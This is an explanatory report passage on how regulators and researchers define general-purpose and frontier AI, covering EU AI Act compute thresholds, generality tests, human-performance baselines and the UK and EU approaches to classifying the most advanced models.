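In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, proposed a limit of 10^22 FLOP, ten times lower than the final one, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. It based the figure on four models with roughly one billion to four billion parameters, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later decided that the examples below 10^23 were a poor guide to the commercial models the Act is meant for, because they included models that academic groups or research non-profits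 had trained only for research. The final guidelines use eight examples, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The change matters a good deal for small models. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The larger figure is more text than Meta used to pretrain its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

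The new limit also fits recital 98 less well than the Commission suggests, as two of its examples show. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It easily passes the recital's test of a billion parameters, and 3.3 trillion tokens is surely a large amount of data, but at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP it misses the criterion. Another has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but meets the criterion because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A provider of a model like the first would be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone, because a court could well give the recital, which is part of the adopted law, more weight than the Commission's guidelines.

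### Why language, and what the exceptions do

The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, sound or images. The argument is reasonable because people can describe almost any mental task in words, so a model that handles words well can at least attempt most of them. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually do less, but still counts those that work from a text description as general-purpose because their output is flexible.

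The consultation draft treated text and images alike but left out speech. A speech-only model could qualify only if its benchmark results were comparable to those of text models. The final version treats speech the same as text. A model that outputs only protein sequences or weather maps can never meet the criterion, however much compute its developer uses.

The criterion alone doesn't determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that meets it is "exceptionally" not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that doesn't meet it can also exceptionally be general-purpose, if it has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In nine of the guidelines' ten worked examples, training used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

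| Model | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | yes | likely general-purpose |
| Trained on text with only 10^22 FLOP, and unable to do a wide range of tasks | no | not general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | yes | not, if it does only this well |
| Reads text aloud | yes | not, if it does only this well |
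| Increases the resolution of images | yes, according to the Commission | not, if it does only this well |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | yes, according to the Commission | not, if it does only this well |
| Plays chess or video games | no | not, if it does only this well |
| Models weather or physical systems | no | not, if it does only this well |
| Generates music from text prompts, including lyrics | yes | not, if it does only this well |
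| Generates sound effects, and speech of low quality | yes | not, if it does only this well |

In six of the ten cases, the criterion indicates a general-purpose model but the Commission concludes the opposite. Its conclusions are sensible, but in those six cases they depend on a judgement that the model's set of tasks is narrow. The criterion was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary, and the Commission doesn't explain how to make it. The examples are also easy to judge, because developers built each narrow model for a single named job.

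The image cases seem to contain a drafting error. They treat a program that sharpens photographs as meeting the criterion, but the criterion covers models that turn text into images, and this program starts from an image. The consultation draft covered any model that could generate images, so the reasoning probably carried over from it.

The treatment of music is harder to defend. The Commission says a text-to-image model may count as general-purpose because it can make a wide range of visual outputs, which suit a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that writes songs from text prompts can make a lullaby, an advertising jingle or a film score, but the Commission calls this a narrow set of tasks. Perhaps pictures serve more purposes than music, since people use them in manuals, shop catalogues and medical leaflets. If so, the Commission should give that reason in the guidelines.

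The AI Office's draft guidelines gave a code-only model as an example of a narrow model, since it could only do coding. The final guidelines drop the example and count code as text, so a large code-only model now meets the criterion. To show that the model isn't general-purpose, its provider would have to argue that writing software is a narrow set of tasks, even though people write software for accounting, games and medical scanners.

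None of the ten cases involves a model that is general-purpose despite being below the limit. This exception may matter more as developers get better results from less compute.

### Counting tasks

Anyone who tries to count tasks runs into the Commission's difficulty with music and code, and researchers haven't agreed on a way round it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a 2023 review by The Future Society, a think tank, of 28 academic and policy definitions of general-purpose AI. The review found that the definitions hadn't converged and that there was much confusion between general-purpose AI, generative AI and foundation models.

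The most concrete suggestion, made by Nicolas Moës of The Future Society in 2022, was for the EU to keep an official list of tasks. A system would be general-purpose if people could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of them ("e.g., ≥ 10") without substantial modification. He offered this as a stopgap until the EU had a standard test of generality.

The answer under such a rule depends on how finely whoever draws up the list divides tasks. Uuk and colleagues looked at O*NET, a US database of occupations that lists about 19,500 task statements and 300 broader work activities, an average of 65 statements per activity. A system that can do ten things on the longer list might cover only one item on the shorter list. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on economic policies as separate tasks. Counted this finely, a speech transcriber that takes minutes,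 captions films and writes up a doctor's dictation does three tasks, whereas the Commission counts one.

Burden and colleagues observe in a footnote that the definitions of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator could count small tasks and require hundreds, or count large domains and require a few, and arrive at much the same set of models. This makes the problem somewhat easier, because a regulator only has to fix one list of tasks or domains and then choose a number to match.

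Any minimum number of tasks would still be arbitrary. If 100 tasks make a wide range, it is hard to believe that 99 don't, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Arbitrary cut-offs can work in law, as speed limits do, but speed has an agreed unit and tasks do not. A provider could therefore contest the count as well as the cut-off. It could also train or configure its model to fall just short of the number, a risk that Uuk and colleagues raise.

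Uuk and colleagues compare counting tasks with three other approaches. The first, measuring performance on benchmarks, identifies systems that attempt many tasks but do them badly, though someone has to choose the benchmarks and the pass mark. The second is adaptability, meaning how easily a system takes on a new task with few or no examples. This approach works for images and robots as well as text. A facial recognition system, for example, can't adapt in this way. The third is emergence, where new abilities appear as developers make a model larger. Emergence is a good sign of generality, but its absence proves little, and nobody can reliably predict it. Uuk and colleagues would call a system general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four, though they think the approaches work best together.

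### Four definitions tried on two models

A speech transcriber is clearly a narrow model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a borderline case, a biology model that can solve chemical synthesis equations and generate treatment plans. The paper counts this model as general-purpose because it takes "broad" to include breadth within one field. The Commission treats the weather model in its guidelines as narrow, although it too can do several things within its field, such as predicting rain and wind.

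Gutierrez and colleagues proposed one of the best-known academic definitions in 2022, while the Act was still in draft. As Uuk and colleagues report it, a system must be able to do several distinct tasks, or "be adapted to" do them, including at least one that its developers did not "intentionally and specifically" train it for. The transcriber ought to fail, but it might pass under the words "be adapted to", because a developer could fine-tune it to identify languages or detect anger in a caller's voice. A biology model that can handle only synthesis equations and treatment plans fails if its developer trained it specifically for both, but passes if it picked up treatment plans unexpectedly, even though its abilities are the same.

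Campos and Laurent edited this definition in 2023 to pick out the riskiest systems. They deleted "be adapted to" and "intentionally" and required the tasks to be "valuable". For example, they argued that once someone has fine-tuned BERT to translate, it can't easily do anything else and poses little risk. The transcriber clearly fails the edited definition. Triguero and colleagues objected that a definition limited to the riskiest models doesn't help research on simpler ones.

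*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) takes the opposite view of models like the BERT translator. It argues that a model is general because of the internal representation it acquires in pretraining, which most later training steps leave in place. A general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single prediction task therefore remains general-purpose. The Act's phrase "capable of competently performing" fits Campos and Laurent's view better, at least when fine-tuning has actually destroyed the model's other abilities. As AI Dungeon shows, a model may keep abilities its new owner doesn't advertise.

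Triguero and colleagues treat generality as a matter of degree. A fixed-purpose system handles one task at a time. A "closed-world" general-purpose system handles several tasks, all known when it is trained, and its developers would have to retrain it to add another. An "open-world" system can also learn new tasks later from little data. The transcriber is fixed-purpose, but it would become a closed-world general-purpose system if its developer also taught it to translate. The biology model is closed-world if it can do only its two tasks, and open-world if it can learn, say, to predict side effects from a handful of examples. These categories describe the differences between models better than a yes-or-no test does, but they would make a poor legal boundary because a system needs only two tasks to count as general-purpose. The paper's stated focus is the design of such systems, not legislation.

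The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* contrasts them with models limited to one function, and Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* adds that the tasks arise "in different contexts". The transcriber has one function, so it doesn't qualify. The biology model has more than one function but perhaps not a wide variety, so the definition doesn't settle whether it qualifies. This doesn't matter for the report, which concentrates on the most capable systems, and those are clearly general-purpose.

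### Measuring generality with a test

The Joint Research Centre's project is the most serious attempt at a test that a regulator could run. Burden and colleagues worked on it in consultation with the AI Office. They started from 14 mental abilities that earlier research had drawn from theories of human intelligence, and kept the four they thought most relevant:

- attention and search,
- comprehension and expression,
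- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction,
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Models that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks, whether through written prompts, speech or a few examples, are excluded before any testing. This rule excludes a transcription model, without anyone having to count its tasks, and a protein model that only continues sequences. A biology model is kept if it can follow written instructions.

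The remaining models take ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a test of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. The regulator either averages the scores and sets a pass mark, or requires the model to pass in a minimum number of areas, such as three of the four. The biology model might do well on reasoning and badly on general comprehension, so its status would depend on which rule the regulator chose.

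Burden and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark, but they tried several on 15 language models. Their average scores show how much depends on it:

| Model | Average score | Pass mark 3.0 | Pass mark 4.0 | Pass mark 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | fails | fails | fails |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.73 | passes | fails | fails |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | passes | fails | fails |
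| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (14 billion parameters) | 4.13 | passes | passes | fails |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | passes | passes | passes |

Eight of the 15 models pass at a threshold of 3.0, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of about 4.0 because it includes the models people intuitively consider general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, but it falls just short of 4.0 in their table.

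Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the 10^25 at which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter, systemic-risk class. But at a pass mark of 4.0, it wouldn't count as a general-purpose model at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails even at 3.0, even though it belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, which prompted lawmakers to write these rules.

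These results suggest that the test measures how capable a model is rather than how broad its abilities are. Burden and colleagues averaged the scores in three ways, one of which heavily penalizes weak areas. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the three averages were 2.30, 2.28 and 2.26, so its abilities were about as evenly spread as those of the stronger models. It could do the same wide range of things, but only at a lower level of difficulty, so a high pass mark excludes it for being less capable. Burden and colleagues also recommend revising the pass mark periodically as models improve. If regulators raised it each time, a model could stop being classified as general-purpose without having changed.

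## Capability measured against people

Researchers often compare models with people, partly because most readers have a rough idea of what a person can do, while a pass mark of 4.0 on the Joint Research Centre's test means little to anyone who hasn't studied its scale. In a 2023 paper on whether developers should let anyone download their most powerful models, Seger and colleagues defined highly capable foundation models as those that show "high performance across a broad domain of cognitive tasks", and added that such models often do these tasks as well as a human or better.

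It isn't clear whether the comparison with a human is a condition or only a description of what high performance tends to look like. If it is only a description, the definition sets no threshold for high performance. If it is a condition, anyone applying it has to decide which human to use, which tasks count, what "often" means, and what time and tools the human gets.

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to take more care over releasing highly capable models than over "present-day foundation models", which then included GPT-4, so they presumably meant models more capable than GPT-4. But they also cited tests of knowledge in areas such as professional medicine, jurisprudence and formal logic as a way to track progress. That description fits MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-4 had already scored close to human experts.

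### Which human, which tasks, how often

Much of the research on these choices comes from the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do any mental work a person can.

The human in a comparison could be a beginner, a typical adult, a working professional, or the best specialist in the field. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes reasoning tests, recruits members of the public. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses 24 people with research experience in the area of their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than an average expert's performance. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, favours a comparison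 with skilled people, since employers hire specialists for most jobs.

The word "cognitive" excludes physical work but doesn't specify how much each mental task should count. If evaluators weight tasks by how often people do them at work, writing emails will count more than proving theorems. Averaging over school subjects would give mathematics far more weight.

"Often" could mean the share of tasks a model can do or how reliably it does any one of them. A model that drafts a sound contract seven times out of ten differs from one that handles seven kinds of legal work perfectly and fails at three others. Unreliability on a single task is common. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a model's results on the same task can vary wildly from one run to the next, especially if the task has many steps.

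People also do better with more time and better tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who compare a model with people to report at least how long those people had and what resources they could use. Testers can underrate people, as they can underrate models, by giving them too little time or no reason to try hard. The standard also suggests matching the conditions to those of a likely attacker where possible, so the right baseline depends on what the comparison is for.

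The opposite mistake is to give people too much help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on six research tasks for which people had eight hours and could use AI tools, and notes that this may have inflated the human scores. A baseline that includes AI tools also rises as AI improves. It can still be the right choice. For example, a regulator deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough would want to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

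### The same scores against three baselines

ARC Prize's results show how much the baseline matters. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains where that figure comes from. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle if at least two of them solved at least part of it. The 100% therefore describes the combined results of a group, and the post reports no known case of one person scoring 100% alone. On the puzzles used for the public ranking, an average of 4.8 people solved each one, so a typical tester got 53% or less. ARC Prize's website also gives an average of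 60%, though it isn't clear for which puzzles.

The table compares five models from ARC Prize's leaderboard with each of these figures.

| Model (2026) | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Typical tester (53%) | ARC Prize's average (60%) | Group of testers (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | above | above | below |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | above | above | below |
| Kimi K3 | 60.4% | above | above | below |
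| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | above | below | below |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 49.3% | below | below | below |

The leaderboard has 38 entries dated from June 9 to November 20, 2026. Thirty of them beat the typical tester, 28 beat the 60% average, and none reaches 100%. These results could be used to argue either that AI has overtaken people on this test or that it hasn't, depending on which of these scores is the benchmark.

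All of these baselines have flaws. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each puzzle they solved within 90 minutes, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles and probably lowered the human average. The models' scores may be too high. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its next test, argues that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. During one check, a Google model correctly used ARC's private numbering of the colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

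### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) made the human comparison more exact by using percentiles. It rates a system on how well it performs and whether it is narrow or general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

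| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
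| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Levels 2 and up compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means literate, fluent English speakers. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so its overall rating was Emerging.

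On this scale, "a human" in Seger and colleagues' definition could mean an unskilled person (level 1) or the median skilled adult (level 2). In 2023, GPT-4 would have met the first standard, but no general system would have met the second.

Morris and colleagues define their comparison group much more precisely than Seger and colleagues do, but their scale is hard to apply consistently. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, and the scale is meant to compare systems with people who have the skill. DALL-E 2 might well have rated lower in a comparison with working illustrators.

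Morris and colleagues also did not specify the tasks or propose a benchmark. They expected the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high, but probably below 100%, and did not set an exact figure. They reasoned that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so they wanted a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. With only two categories, a biology model that does a dozen jobs within its field is grouped with a chess program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades generality on five levels, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task.

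### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks and their weights instead. It defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. It identifies those abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

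Their version has ten areas worth ten points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. Each area's points are divided among specific skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, four points are for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for judging what other people know, one for planning, and one for adaptation, which means finding an unstated rule from feedback on right and wrong guesses. GPT-5 got seven of the ten, losing two on rules from examples and one on adaptation.

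| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

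GPT-5's total depends heavily on the weights. It has 36 of 40 points (90%) in the first four areas, which are mostly about text, and 21 of 60 (35%) in the other six. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a model that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing each area's score along with the total.

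Hendrycks and colleagues think developers often hide such gaps with workarounds. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They argue that this gives an illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that takes days or weeks. For a regulator, though, a workaround that succeeds is still a capability, because hacking a power station does the same harm whether or not the attacker needed notes.

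The weakest part of the method is the adult it uses as a standard. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every listed area, which is more than a university degree implies. Hendrycks and colleagues score two models but no people, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5's 57%, and an ordinary graduate might well fall short of 100%. The method describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, so graders must judge whether a model can do each one, and they may disagree. The project's page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, neither of which is a leading model now.

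Burnell and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they divide cognition into ten abilities, but their list differs and includes social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking. They propose giving the same tests under the same conditions to models and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of people a model beats on each ability.

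Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with invented systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the abilities, including attention and learning. They also use a much lower baseline than Morris and colleagues. For example, beating half of all adults with a secondary education at medical diagnosis is easy, since hardly any of them are doctors.

### Late 2026, test by test

ARC-AGI-3 uses the lowest human bar, the general public. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested 458 people in San Francisco for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with the median among people who completed the same level. A model scores 100% if it takes no more actions than that median on every level.

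In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% on November 17. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this means only that at least two people beat each one. In its data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human median leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so a model that matches it is further ahead of the typical member of the public than its score suggests.

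The model's test conditions matter as much as the people's. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the first arrangement looks like the fairer comparison. In a third arrangement, Astra could also write and run its own code. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and goals.

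Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by specialists in many academic subjects, and it has no human baseline. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. No one person could answer most of the exam, so Fable 5.2 is far ahead of any single human, but it is probably behind a panel of specialists who each answer the questions in their own field.

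Three other tests compare AI with people who do the work for a living. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and had judges decide whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the hardest of the tests that compare AI with people, because the agent has to deliver finished work that a client would accept.

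The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems did better against a broader field, taking the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, according to the news agency AFP.

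*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both could ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Generalists would normally refer such difficult cases as the journal's to specialists, so 36% is a low bar for medicine as a whole. The emergency cases are better evidence because they are closer to the work generalists do.

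### Turning a profile into a yes or no

Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3, well above the typical person, but does worse than a professional on most freelance projects. Smaller models can be even more uneven. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though both are puzzle tests from the same foundation that require basic reasoning and no special knowledge.

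A yes-or-no definition has to reduce such a profile to one answer, and the answer depends on the rule used. GPT-5 averages 57% in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, so it passes if the bar is an average of half marks. It narrowly fails if it must reach half marks in most areas, because it gets more than half the points in exactly five of the ten. It clearly fails if every area must be adequate, because it scores zero for storing memories. Seger and colleagues' "often" suggests a looser standard than "most", and GPT-5 would probably meet it.

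Their definition therefore admits nearly every leading model today. GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models do well on a broad range of mental tasks, and they match or beat people, including some professionals, on many of them. Only an unusually strict reading would exclude any of these models, such as one requiring a model to equal the median skilled adult at most tasks. Todd notes that DeepMind's 2025 update of the levels scale rated existing systems as Emerging on that reading. The update came before most of the results above.

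The definition still excludes some models. The 0.9-billion-parameter K2 model for phones surely fails, and so does NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, if its 1.9% score on ARC-AGI-2 is representative of its other abilities. Many models fall between these and the leaders, including Kimi K3 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and their status depends on which human and which tasks a regulator chooses for the comparison.

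ARC-AGI-3, a harder test, separates the leaders from this middle group, but perhaps not for long. Of the 19 leaderboard entries since June with an ARC-AGI-3 score, six are above 96%, nine are below 8%, and four are in between. Eight months before GPT-6.2 reached 100%, every model scored below 8%. The human baseline stays roughly constant while models improve, so more and more of them reach it.

This is partly a strength for Seger and colleagues' purpose. They avoided the word "frontier" because a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones overtake it. A threshold based on human performance continues to include that model. The growing number of models that meet the threshold matters more to a legislature that wants to put expensive duties on a handful of companies.

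A legislature could keep the human comparison but raise the bar, for instance by requiring models to match paid professionals on a fixed share of real projects. That share would largely determine which models the law covers. Based on Remote Labor Index figures from November 2026, a cut-off of one project in three would cover Fable 5.2 but not Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, while one in five would cover all three.

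## Capability measured against the most advanced models

As models improve, more of them pass a human baseline. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem because the threshold rises whenever a better model appears, so the number of models above it need not grow. The UK government took this approach in 2023 with the term "frontier AI", and the EU AI Act uses it to decide which general-purpose models are subject to its strictest requirements.

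### Frontier AI and the UK's three categories

The UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* as a discussion paper for the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, used the same comparison but also included narrow AI whose capabilities could cause harm.

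Because the UK wording includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, it always covers the best existing model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July, described frontier models as large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that covers only unfinished models, because a model can't exceed the existing models once it is one of them.

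In February 2024 the government published its response to a consultation on AI regulation, which split the field into three categories.

| Category | What it covers | How capable it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable general-purpose AI | foundation models that can perform a wide variety of tasks | matches or exceeds today's most advanced models |
| Highly capable narrow AI | foundation models that can perform a narrow set of tasks, normally in one field such as biology | matches or exceeds today's most advanced models |
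| Agentic AI | systems that complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet | competent; no comparison with other models |

The first category means the same thing as frontier AI. The government added that such models generally range from novice to expert ability, with some superhuman results. That was a fair description of the models of early 2024, but it has become outdated much faster than the comparison with the most advanced models.

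The second category covers models that a general comparison would miss. A protein model would never match GPT-4 across general tasks, however good it was at biology. The category only makes sense if models are compared with the best in their own field, but the wording doesn't specify this. Even then, a weak model would count as the "most advanced" if it were the only one in its field. The government expected highly capable narrow AI to be superhuman at its task, which would exclude the weak model, but it described this as a general tendency, not a requirement.

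Agentic AI differs from the other two categories because its definition describes how a system works and doesn't measure its capability against the most advanced models. It also overlaps heavily with the first category now that developers build their leading models to work as agents. None of the three categories carried legal duties, and the government was still deciding which developers it might eventually regulate.

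### Which models are the most advanced

Applying "match or exceed the most advanced models" requires already knowing which models those are, which is what the definition was supposed to establish.

One solution is to define "the most advanced" as the single best model. This test is precise, but it usually covers only one model, and rarely the same one for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee of which model led the group's index of general capability. GPT-4 led for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Under this test, a developer could gain and lose the duties of a frontier company within a quarter. Models can also tie for the lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as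 sharing first place in October.

The phrase can also mean a leading group of models. The drafters surely meant this, since they wrote "models" in the plural. This reading needs a cutoff, but neither the UK nor the EU has said how far behind the best model a member of the group can be.

The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it means the day of the Bletchley summit, the bar has stayed at roughly GPT-4's level since 2023, and nearly every leading model clears it. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the bar changes as the leading models do. It is also unclear which capabilities have to match, since a model may tie with the leader at mathematics but trail badly at programming.

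### High-impact capabilities in the EU

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act classifies a general-purpose model with these capabilities as having "systemic risk". It requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

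In practice the Act has a way round the circle, since it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The definition still matters because a provider can dispute the presumption. The European Commission explained in its 2025 guidelines how that works:

1. The provider estimates the training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.
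2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities. It should include the benchmark results it has, or forecasts of them, for example from an analysis of how scores rise with scale. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe things like the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use.
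3. The Commission looks at all of this and at how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before a rejection, the provider sees a draft of the decision and can respond.
4. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, they end on the day the provider hears of it. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify again.

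The provider bears the burden of proof throughout. It can't meet that burden by citing its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a systemic risk that the model still has.

The Commission says that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level and expects the bar to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". It also treats having these capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". This adopts the plural reading, but the definition remains circular. Providers know that a model must not be among the most advanced if it is to avoid classification, but not how many models count as most advanced.

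The timing of the assessment makes a model more likely to count as one of the most advanced. The Commission judges this "at the time of notification", and notification can come before training begins. A provider may therefore have to compare the abilities its model will have at release, perhaps half a year later, with those of models that already exist. A model that will be slightly behind its rivals at release can still look like one of the most advanced at notification.

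Forecasts of a model's capability may be too low, because a provider that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to underestimate and because post-training can raise capability well above what pretraining suggested. The duty to notify again covers this only if somebody checks the forecasts.

The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later.

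### Putting models on one scale

Deciding whether a model is "among" the leaders requires measuring how far behind them it is. A single benchmark does this poorly, because strong models all score near 100% on an easy test and weak ones all score near zero on a hard one. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have no test in common.

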